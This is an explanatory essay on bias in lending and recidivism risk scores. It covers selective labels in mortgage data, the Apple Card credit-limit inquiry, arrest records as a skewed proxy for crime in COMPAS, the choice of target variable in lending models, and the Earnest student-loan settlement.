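They also needed the default rate of borrowers who had only just qualified. To estimate it, they used the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators examine how well banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in these areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, borderline borrowers default 30 per cent of the time. Comparing this rate with the average borrower's shows how much lenders know. Lenders with no useful information would approve people at random, so the two rates would be equal. Among minority borrowers, 6.9 per cent of borderline borrowers defaulted, compared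 with 5.5 per cent overall. For non-minority borrowers, the rates were 6.3 and 4.2 per cent.

In the fitted model, the typical error in a minority applicant's score was 2.2 times as large as in a non-minority applicant's. Blattner and Nelson then reduced the error for minority applicants to match that for non-minority applicants and recalculated the lender's decisions. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4 to 45.4 per cent, while the rate for others stayed at 54.5 per cent. This closed about half of the 17-percentage-point gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer mistaken refusals.

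This improvement, claimed in the paper's abstract for "disadvantaged groups", does not hold for low-income applicants. Their approval rate rose only from 35.7 to 36.5 per cent, leaving almost the whole gap in place. More precise scores would have done more to help lenders avoid bad loans to this group than to help the group get loans. The estimate for low-income applicants is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to them.

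The figure for minority applicants depends on several simplifications. Lenders in the model compete until they make no profit, lose 40 per cent of a loan when a borrower defaults, and can only approve or refuse applicants, whereas real lenders can also charge risky borrowers more. These lenders also know how noisy each group's scores are. The default rates for borderline borrowers come from people refinancing homes in poorer areas, who may differ from first-time buyers. The calculation also assumes that scores could be equally precise across groups. If unstable incomes cause part of the noise, fuller records would close less of the gap, so the estimate of half is probably closer to an upper limit than to the likely effect.

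### What past refusals hide

A lender who has always refused applicants with fewer than three accounts has no evidence that the rule is wrong. This is the problem of selective labels, and it is large in mortgage lending. In Blattner and Nelson's data, 27 million applications ended without a loan and 20 million with one. (They counted an application as refused if no mortgage followed within three quarters, so some of these people may simply have changed their minds.)

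The lender's past decisions can carry the gap into the next model. If the lender rejected everyone with a thin file, the training data contain no such borrowers, and the model's predictions for them are based only on people with thick files. Suppose instead that the lender accepted thin-file applicants who had large savings, and 95 per cent of them repaid. A model without data on savings will predict the same repayment rate for everyone with a thin file. At first it will overestimate how many of them repay, and the losses may later persuade the lender that people with thin files are riskier than they are.

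A refusal also keeps the applicant's credit file thin, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. The next lender then has just as little information about them. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", a term they adapt from research on unemployment that persists because of past unemployment.

The information in a credit file can also be lopsided. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, payday lenders do not usually report loans that customers pay off, but unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports. A customer who repays ten such loans and fails to repay the eleventh may therefore have a report that shows only the unpaid one. The regulator also cites a 2013 finding that 5 per cent of consumers had errors in their reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

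But the cycle may begin before lenders refuse anyone. Bakker and colleagues found that 69 per cent of Black Americans and 31 per cent of white Americans have a payment at least 90 days late on record by the age of 25. Most of these debts are credit cards, student loans and ordinary bills that went to collection agencies. Bakker and colleagues suggest that early missed payments may lead to refusals, and so to the thin files that Blattner and Nelson observed later. Income data covering more than a decade explained only 30 per cent of the racial gap in repayment. Part of the disparity is therefore structural and exists before a mortgage lender makes any decision, though its origins are still unclear.

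### Flexible models and the inference of race

A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups in two ways. The first requires no information about race. Suppose the risk of default is 2 per cent for people with little debt, 4 per cent for people with moderate debt and 12 per cent for people with heavy debt, and the three categories are equally large. The best straight-line fit predicts 1, 6 and 11 per cent. A flexible model predicts all three correctly, which raises the predicted risk by one point at both extremes and lowers it by two points in the middle. A racial group with disproportionately many people at the extremes will therefore look riskier than before, even if its average debt is typical.

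A flexible model may also infer a borrower's race from a combination of other inputs. If Black borrowers default more often for reasons missing from the file, the model can then raise their predicted risk even though race is not an input.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tried to separate the two effects. They compared a traditional model with machine learning, using 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. The researchers then moved from the old model to the new one in two steps, adding race to the inputs in one and making the model more flexible in the other. They attributed most of the change to flexibility. The split depends on the order of the steps, as with the career breaks in the hiring example, but they note in a VoxEU column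 that the general result does not. On this evidence, a lender could widen the gap without the model inferring who is Black.

A wider gap in predicted risk doesn't necessarily mean fewer loans. When Fuster and colleagues simulated how lenders would respond, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates between groups but also helped disadvantaged groups get approved. A borrower who pays a higher rate than others might still be better off than without a loan.

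Albanesi and Vamossy's results depend on the sample in a similar way. In the full sample, people in mostly Black and Hispanic areas rose by about one percentile when the new model replaced the credit score. Among people with mortgages, whose actual race was known, Black and Hispanic borrowers dropped by about one percentile. A lender has already approved everyone in the mortgage group, so the result for them may not apply to people lenders turned away.

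### The Apple Card

Most of the spouses who complained about the Apple Card in November 2019 had not been refused credit. Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder who backed David Heinemeier Hansson's complaint, said that his limit was ten times his wife's. He added that the couple had "no separate bank or credit card accounts", according to PaymentsJournal. Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days, but a bank under public attack might do this even if the original limits were sound.

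The New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and used regression analysis to examine the bank's decisions. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. When it asked the bank to explain its decisions on the applicants who had complained, the bank could point in every case to lawful factors such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments.

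Spouses received different terms largely because their individual credit histories differed. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders judge each applicant on their own history, though many of those who complained thought that sharing bank accounts and assets entitled them to the same terms. Couples often deal with unequal credit histories by making one spouse an authorised user of the other's card, which involves no credit check and may count for less in the user's own credit history. The Apple Card did not allow authorised users, so both spouses had to apply, and both saw their limits.

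The regulator was more critical of how the bank treated its customers. Hansson had complained that the customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the gap. The law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused an application, not when it set a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months before appealing. The regulator thought the rush to launch the card had left the bank unprepared for surprising results. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period after the complaints, and Apple's website now describes the data used in credit decisions.

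A husband's credit limit could be 20 times his wife's, even though they share their money, because the bank used sex to set limits, because her credit file was thin, or because she really was a greater risk. The bank did not explain its limits, so customers could not tell which was true and reasonably suspected sex discrimination. The unexplained difference was a reason to examine the bank's records, but it did not prove that the bank had discriminated.

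The regulator's finding has limits too. A couple might pay a mortgage from a joint account for 15 years with only the husband's name on the loan. A regression comparing the wife with men who also have short credit histories would show that the bank treated her equally, but not that her short history is a fair measure of her reliability. Testing that would require data on how often women in her position repay, which the regulator did not publish. It did say that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when lenders obey the law. But Bakker and colleagues found nearly identical average scores for men and women, which is evidence against a general penalty for women, though not against one for wives whose husbands hold the accounts.

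### Adding rent and other data

Lenders can try to make up for thin credit files by adding other data. Goldman Sachs tried this after the launch of the Apple Card. It let some applicants with little or no credit history, whom it would otherwise have refused, share records of their past purchases of Apple devices. Those it approved got a limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the trial because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

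Information beyond the credit score can reduce mistaken refusals. When the lender in Blattner and Nelson's model had to decide by credit score alone, the rate of mistaken refusals among minority applicants rose from 9.7 to 14.0 per cent. The New York regulator mentions utility bills and the flow of money through a bank account as possible additions, but warns that such data can also be inaccurate or lead to discrimination.

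Rent is a promising addition to credit records because it is a large monthly bill, like a loan payment. Toh estimates that reporting rent payments could substantially raise the scores of about 43 per cent of American renters, who probably have low scores or none but have kept up with their rent. Another 17 per cent probably have low scores or none and have fallen behind, so they would gain less or even lose. These estimates come from a 2024 survey in which people rated their own credit, not from credit files.

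The Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial that compared renters whose payments were reported to the bureaus with renters whose reporting had not yet started. Reporting made tenants with low or no scores more likely to score above 601, according to NLIHC, a housing advocacy group. Renters who had scores gained an average of 12 points, CRE Daily reports.

Higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, however. Many reporting schemes pass on only the payments that tenants make on time. This raises scores but does not help a lender distinguish a tenant who always pays on time from one who often pays late. Reporting missed payments as well would help lenders tell them apart, but it would hurt some people who already struggle to borrow. According to Toh, 31 per cent of renters with unmet credit needs would gain little or might lose, compared with 9 per cent of other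 renters.

Rent reporting has probably had little effect on lending so far. According to Fannie Mae's *Positive rent payment reporting*, its underwriting software can take 12 months of rent payments into account, but few credit files contain them. In a survey that Toh cites, 13 per cent of renters said that a credit bureau received their rent payments in 2025. FICO's *Has the Reporting of Rental Data to the Credit Reporting Agencies (CRAs) Increased?* puts the figure at 3.5 per cent, based on credit files. Fewer than one in 1,300 people with a FICO score had started with no credit account and gained a score because their rent was reported.

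## Arrest as a stand-in for crime

A lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repaid, but a court that releases a defendant learns only whether the police arrested that person again. Nobody records offending itself, so someone who sells drugs for two years without getting caught counts as a success, and someone arrested by mistake counts as a failure.

Recidivism scores use rearrest as their target variable. Northpointe's manual defines recidivism as a new offence, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that COMPAS relies on arrest data. Researchers also check the scores against rearrest. If arrests misrepresent crime, this check shares the score's fault and will not reveal it.

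Suppose 40 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend within two years. The police arrest 50 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 70 per cent in group B. The recorded rates are then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent and 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 per cent. The structural difference is zero, so the whole 8-point gap is label bias. A score that used these recorded rates as the groups' risks would look perfectly calibrated.

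More records of the same kind make an analyst more confident in a false conclusion. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, so the analyst could not rule out that the groups are equal. With 10,000 in each, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the analyst would be almost certain that group B is riskier. Biased arrests can also hide a real difference. If 56 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B offended, both groups would have a recorded rate of 28 per cent.

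### How far arrests are tilted

The evidence that arrests are a racially skewed measure of crime is strongest for drug offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrested Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. According to figures that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, Black people make up about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests. Arrests per user are therefore nearly three times as high for Black people as for everyone else. Police decisions may not explain the whole difference, because a count of users ignores how often and how openly each person uses or sells drugs.

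Part of the reason is where the police look. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to more arrests of Black people who delivered drugs than of white people who did. Another study, which measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones, found that some neighbourhoods got more speeding tickets than others for the same amount of speeding.

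Police have less discretion about whether to make an arrest for violent crimes than for other crimes. The racial mix of violent offenders described by victims in American crime surveys also roughly matches the mix among people arrested for violence. Many researchers therefore treat rearrest for violence as a nearly unbiased measure of violent reoffending.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, and the police had recorded both as Black or white. The shares that led to an arrest were as follows:

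| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders for every type of crime here, contrary to the usual assumption. On these figures, rearrest for violence would understate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

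Most of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan.

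Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some police forces may also fail to report incidents that did not end in an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The estimated effect of race also varied with the type of crime and the sample. After adjustment for the circumstances of each crime, the difference in arrest rates between white and Black offenders nearly vanished for assaults, remained for robbery, and was too uncertain to determine for murder and rape. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black.

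These results are compatible with a meta-analysis, cited by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects. An officer may be more likely to arrest a Black suspect than a white one in the same situation, even while the police of a mostly Black city solve few of its assaults. Fogliato and colleagues mention a study of violent crimes that a Black and a white person committed together, in which the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested.

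The FBI figures also leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The figures include nothing from Florida, where ProPublica's defendants lived.

The target of the COMPAS general recidivism score mixes drug arrests, which probably exaggerate the difference in offending between Black and white defendants, with assault arrests, which may understate it, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown. Arrests distort the inputs too, since a defendant's criminal history is a record of past arrests. The distortion also extends beyond race. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a score trained on arrests may seriously underestimate the risk that sex offenders will reoffend.

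### What unrecorded crime would do to the COMPAS results

A sensitivity analysis calculates how much bias in arrest data would overturn a result, even when the size of the actual bias is unknown. In their 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues suppose that some white defendants without a new arrest did reoffend, and call them "hidden recidivists". For simplicity, they assume that the police arrested nobody by mistake and caught every Black defendant who reoffended. The hidden recidivists therefore represent the extra share of white reoffenders who escaped arrest, compared with Black reoffenders.

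The base rates in ProPublica's original file were 12 points apart. If another 12 per cent of the white defendants, or 294 people, were hidden recidivists, the two groups would have reoffended equally often. The effect on the error rates depends on how many of the 294 COMPAS had flagged. If that number is h, the rates for white defendants become

false positive rate = (349 − h)/(1,488 − 294)

false negative rate = (461 + 294 − h)/(966 + 294).

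The other figures come from ProPublica's counts. COMPAS flagged 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, and gave low scores to 461 of the 966 who had one.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if COMPAS flagged no hidden recidivists | 29% | 60% | 59% |
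| White, if it flagged them as often as known recidivists | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, if it flagged all of them | 5% | 37% | 94% |

The error rates stay unequal in every case, and at least one of the two gaps must be larger than ProPublica found. The false positive gap narrows only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden recidivists, and the false negative gap narrows only if it gave low scores to fewer than 48 per cent of them. These conditions cannot both be true, because the two shares must add up to 100 per cent.

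This weakens the defence that unequal base rates made unequal errors unavoidable. If both groups really offended equally often, a score could have had equal error rates and equal predictive values, but COMPAS would have failed to achieve them. In the fourth row of the table, 77 per cent of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants. COMPAS would then have rated Black defendants more harshly than equally dangerous white ones, which is unfair even by Northpointe's preferred measure.

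A small number of undetected reoffenders could overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated across races. The usual statistical test shows that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. If just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being rearrested, the test would instead show that reoffending rates differed by race among defendants with the same score. That is the worst case, but when Fogliato and colleagues required the undetected reoffenders to be spread over several scores, 30 were enough to change the result.

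The evidence that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups has the same weakness. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that it ranked about 69 per cent of pairs correctly in each group. If 12 per cent of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 51 to 84 per cent. So COMPAS may have predicted arrests equally well for both groups without predicting offending equally well.

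An apparent bias can also disappear when the analysis allows for crimes that led to no arrest. Fogliato and colleagues built their own score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9 per cent of the white offenders who committed new crimes had escaped arrest, the score would have been calibrated for reoffending. In that case, adjusting it to match the arrest records would have biased it against Black offenders.

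*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 14 datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Measures that compare how often predictions come true were the most fragile when records were bad. The most robust measure compares the share of each group that gets a favourable prediction. It is robust because it does not depend on the recorded outcome, but for the same reason it ignores real differences in risk.

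The calculations for COMPAS assume that white offenders escape arrest more often than Black offenders. This is plausible for drug offences, but the later study of 16 states suggests the opposite for violence. In that case, counting Black defendants who reoffended without being arrested would make the score look more lenient towards Black defendants. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) concludes that neither calibration nor equal error rates are suitable tests for COMPAS, because both take the recorded outcomes for granted.

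### Why a useful input can make a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input to a risk score can make it worse when the recorded outcome is a biased stand-in for the true one. Designers often include every input they have because they expect useful inputs to improve the score and the fitting procedure to give the others little weight.

Imagine two men with two past arrests each. Police catch half of all offences in the first man's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second man's, so the records suggest that the first committed 4 offences and the second 8. But a record is partly luck, so a better estimate lies closer to the average. Suppose that the average is 4 offences in both neighbourhoods, that the best estimate lies halfway between the average and the record, and that both men carry on as before:

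| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences suggested by the record | 4 | 8 |
| Best estimate of future offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both men the same score. If the designer adds the neighbourhood, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the first man and gives him a higher score, although he will probably commit fewer crimes. The new input makes the score better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

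Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a general rule. Adding an input changes the average squared error in predicting the true outcome by

V − 2C.

Here V is the variance that the extra input adds to the predictions among people who are alike in all the other inputs. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, which is positive if the people whose predictions rise really do offend more. The error grows whenever C is less than half of V, as it is in the example, where C is negative. If the records differ from the truth only by random noise, C equals V, and the extra input reduces the error as usual.

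Researchers can estimate V from real arrest data, but not C, which depends on offences that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and simulated the offending. One model used age and the number of past arrests. A second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The first model predicted the simulated crimes better when people in those districts offended less than others of the same age and with the same record. The second did better when they offended more by a large enough margin. Choosing the inputs therefore requires an assumption about crime that arrest records cannot confirm.

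Leaving location out of a model does not always favour Black defendants. In a mostly Black city where police solve few assaults, a model that includes the city may give people scores that are too low, and leaving it out would raise them. Jabri found that neighbourhood data barely improved predictions of rearrest in Broward County, and even that small improvement may not extend to predicting crime.

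In medicine, researchers can check predictions against something closer to the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined the health-care programme that used an algorithm to predict patients' costs, working with an artificial dataset that imitates the original records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic facts such as race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

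### Whether race itself raises COMPAS scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the bolder claim that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that ordinary AI models then enlarge the bias. Using 60,789 COMPAS scores that ProPublica obtained from Broward County, they compared Black people with similar people of other races by three methods.

The first method gives some people more weight than others so that the two groups have the same mix of traits such as age. The second matches Black people with similar people of other races and discards those without a good match. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into small sets of similar people and compares scores across races within each set. With these methods, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that being Black raises a person's score by 12 to 19 per cent.

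They then trained a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict who would have a high score. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have one. In the model's predictions, they were 2.66 times as likely. (An earlier paper by one of them reported similar amplification in mortgage decisions.)

The paper inverts this ratio, so that it falls from 0.4821 to 0.3755, and calls the change 10.66 percentage points. That figure is the change in the ratio between the two groups' rates. It does not mean that the model flagged an extra 10.66 per cent of Black people. Suppose 40 per cent of Black people and 19.3 per cent of others had high scores, and the model flagged 30 and 11.3 per cent. The ratio would fall by about the reported amount, yet the model would flag fewer Black people, and the gap between the groups would narrow from 21 to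 19 points. A model that flags fewer people overall can produce this pattern, as a stricter cut-off did for COMPAS's false positive rates.

The outcome these models predict is a bigger problem. The paper's text describes the estimate of 12 to 19 per cent both as a difference in risk scores and as a gap in recidivism rates. According to its appendix, the outcome is COMPAS's own score from 1 to 10, not rearrest. The logistic regression therefore imitates COMPAS. It shows that an imitation can have a larger disparity than the original, but not that COMPAS enlarged a disparity in arrests.

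Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also call ProPublica's file the "training dataset" of COMPAS, and attribute 79 per cent of the bias to the data and 21 per cent to the model. But Northpointe cannot have built COMPAS on this file, because ProPublica compiled it from scores that COMPAS had already produced. Any bias in the COMPAS formula is already in those scores, and they count it as bias in the data.

Even the estimate for the scores is doubtful. A causal comparison needs people who are alike in everything else that affects the score, including their questionnaire answers. The paper says it controls for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but criminal history is missing from its list of variables, which includes age, sex, marital status, language and legal status. Northpointe also says ProPublica's data lack several of the risk factors COMPAS uses, according to *Algorithmic Fairness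 Datasets* (2022).

The methods may therefore have compared a Black man with four previous arrests to a white man of the same age with none. Black defendants in Broward County were more likely to have previous arrests, so such comparisons would make race look more important than it is. Rudin and colleagues, whose data did include criminal histories, found that race hardly helped to explain the scores after accounting for age.

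There is a case for not controlling for criminal history when estimating how race affects COMPAS scores. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, race raises their scores partly through longer records, and matching people on their records would hide that effect. But an estimate without this control would combine the effects of policing, poverty and any real difference in offending. It would not show that COMPAS treats two people with the same answers differently.

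Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider rearrest only when they test a "fair" model, which must give high scores to the same share of each group. They argue that such a model need not endanger the public, because a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime. The health-care example shows that this is possible in principle.

Their results illustrate it poorly. Of the 1,244 people in the test, 441 were arrested again. The ordinary model had flagged 210 of them, and the fair model flagged 20. The fair model treated the groups almost equally because it rated about 98 per cent of everyone as low risk. Biased policing may explain why police caught these 441 people and not other offenders, but it does not make these people harmless. The missed flags would do the public no harm only if most of those people were innocent or had done something too minor to matter,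 which the data do not show.

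## What lenders choose to predict

Recidivism scores predict arrests because courts have no record of crime itself. Lenders have several usable records and must choose which one to predict: whether an applicant will default, how much profit the loan will earn, whether the applicant will accept a given interest rate, or what the lender's own staff would have decided. Two models with different targets can treat the same group quite differently, even if each predicts its target perfectly.

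| Target variable | What the lender records | What the record leaves out | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Missed payments on approved loans | Why the borrower stopped paying; how refused applicants would have done | People with expensive loans or few savings |
| Profit | Interest, fees, costs and losses | What the loan cost the borrower | People who want small loans or repay early; people who compare few offers |
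| Response to price | Which offers customers accepted | Whether they knew of a better offer | People who compare few offers |
| Past decisions | Approvals, refusals and prices | Whether the applicants could repay | Anyone whom the staff treated unfairly |

### What a default record leaves out

Default records are more reliable than arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A lender notices every missed payment, and its software counts the days overdue the same way for every borrower.

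The repayment record still depends on the terms of the loan. On a 30-year mortgage of $300,000, the monthly payment is about $1,610 at 5 per cent interest and $1,799 at 6 per cent. A borrower who can pay at most $1,700 a month will repay the loan at 5 per cent and default at 6 per cent. If a lender charges one group more than another for the same risk, it will later record more defaults in that group, which will make the higher rate look justified.

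Whether a borrower defaults also depends on the servicer, the company that collects the payments. Suppose that 10 of every 100 borrowers in each of two groups lose their income for a few months. The servicer lets six of the 10 in the first group postpone their payments, but only two of the 10 in the second. If the others who lost income default and everyone else repays, the recorded default rate will be 4 per cent in the first group and 8 per cent in the second. The two groups were equally reliable, so the whole gap is label bias.

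Wealth is a harder case. Two borrowers with the same salary both lose their jobs for four months. One keeps paying from savings, while the other has none and defaults. The record is accurate because the lender loses money on the second loan, and the gap in wealth is a structural difference. Using default as the label introduces label bias only if the lender wanted to know who is careful with money, which default measures rather badly.

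### Same risk, different profit

Suppose Ana and Ben each want to borrow $200,000 for a year. Each has a 2 per cent chance of default, and a default would cost the lender 40 per cent of the loan, so the expected loss is 0.8 per cent. The lender borrows the money at 4 per cent. It therefore breaks even at 4.8 per cent, earns $400 if either accepts 5 per cent, and earns $1,400 at 5.5 per cent.

Ana has asked four lenders for quotes. Ben has asked only this one.

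| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting 5% | 60% | 80% |
| Expected profit at 5% | $240 | $320 |
| Chance of accepting 5.5% | 10% | 70% |
| Expected profit at 5.5% | $140 | $980 |

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally likely to default, but Ben compares fewer offers. A model that predicts default gives them the same score. A lender that predicts their response to price and maximises profit offers Ana 5 per cent and Ben 5.5, so Ben pays $1,000 more for the same risk. The model's prediction about Ben is correct, and better data would only help the lender find more people like him. If one racial group compares fewer offers than another, perhaps because fewer lenders operate where its members live, that group will pay more on average even if the model has no information about anyone's race.

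If the lender can make only one of the two loans, a default model ranks them equally, but a profit model ranks Ben's higher. A profit target can therefore make a group both more likely to get a loan and more likely to overpay for it.

Refinancing creates a similar difference among real borrowers. People who keep an old mortgage after interest rates fall keep paying the old rate. According to *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Black and Hispanic borrowers pay over half a percentage point more than white borrowers, mainly because white borrowers more often refinance or move when rates fall. A large gap would remain even if everyone had started with the same rate. A borrower who never refinances may be no more likely to default than one who does, but is worth more to the loan's owner.

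### Mortgages on which someone else bears the risk

Researchers can't easily show that a lender charges for anything besides risk, because the lender may know things about a borrower that they don't. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by studying American mortgages on which someone other than the lender bears most of the cost of default.

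Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. They charge a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insures other mortgages against default. The interest rate on a guaranteed loan has three main parts: the market cost of money, the guarantee fee, and the lender's margin. Suppose two people borrow on the same day with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. The first two parts are the same for both, so if one pays 4 per cent and the other 4.08, the extra 0.08 points can't be a charge for the risk of default, because the lender has already passed that risk on.

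Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk on both kinds of guaranteed loan, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year. In a 2019 draft, they had estimated $765 million, with rate gaps of 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points comes to about $237 in the first year.

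They also compared ordinary lenders with "fintech" lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms. The racial gaps were similar for loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The fintech gaps were smaller for FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Gaps remained even without face-to-face meetings, which suggests that prejudice in those meetings was not the whole cause. The results fit better with lenders charging more to people who are unlikely to look elsewhere, which software can do as well as a loan officer. But this is an inference from prices, which don't show what any lender's formula was predicting. Borrowers also choose their lenders, so the two groups of borrowers may differ in other ways.

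Other economists doubt that there is much of a gap. Borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee, in exchange for a lower rate, so comparing rates alone may mislead. *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (Hollier, 2020) reports that Federal Reserve economists found rates 2 to 3 basis points higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers, but that these borrowers also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (CU Times, 2022) describes a later study by the economist Popick that counted points, credits and fees as well as interest. It found that Black borrowers still paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers, in present value, over 30 years on a conventional $200,000 loan to buy a home. For FHA loans the difference was $542.

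*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses newer data, finds almost no gap in cost but a gap in approvals, even between applicants to the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in approval and slightly larger gaps in cost. This is roughly what we would expect if software applied the same risk standard to everyone and lenders still had some freedom over price, though the correlation has other possible explanations. The approval gap is also disputed. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of it to observable differences in risk, and at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points to risk factors missing from the data.

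On this evidence, any price gap at the time of borrowing is small, and much smaller than the gap that later opens through refinancing. Bartlett and colleagues' method is still useful because it rules out the usual defence that borrowers who paid more were riskier.

### A model trained to copy earlier decisions

A lender can also train a model on its staff's decisions instead of its customers' repayments. Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of doing this, among other things. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations and Earnest's promises. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing by settling.

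Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, for which staff chose the inputs and weights they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often former students of a given college default. Two nurses with the same salary and debts could therefore get different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement contains no figures for the size of the disparity or for how well the input predicted default.

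Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the model on approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to weigh them and no established way to record exceptions. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm.

In 2019 Earnest also began offering new loans to students. The attorney general alleged that the company designed the model for these loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model's target was Earnest's past decisions. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups would have repaid, but the staff approved 70 in one group and 50 in the other. A model that copied the staff perfectly would repeat the gap, and its developers would measure its accuracy as 100 per cent. Removing the college default rate from the new model's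 inputs might not help, because the old decisions would still reflect that rate, and other inputs, such as the type of degree, could partly substitute for it.

Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before assessing whether they could repay. A better target variable could not have helped them, because no model scored their full applications.

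The attorney general also alleged that Earnest gave some applicants the wrong reason for a refusal. Employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu lacked some of the educational inputs that the models used. Employees who could not find the real reason chose another one. An applicant whose college had lowered the score might then try to fix a problem that had not affected the decision.

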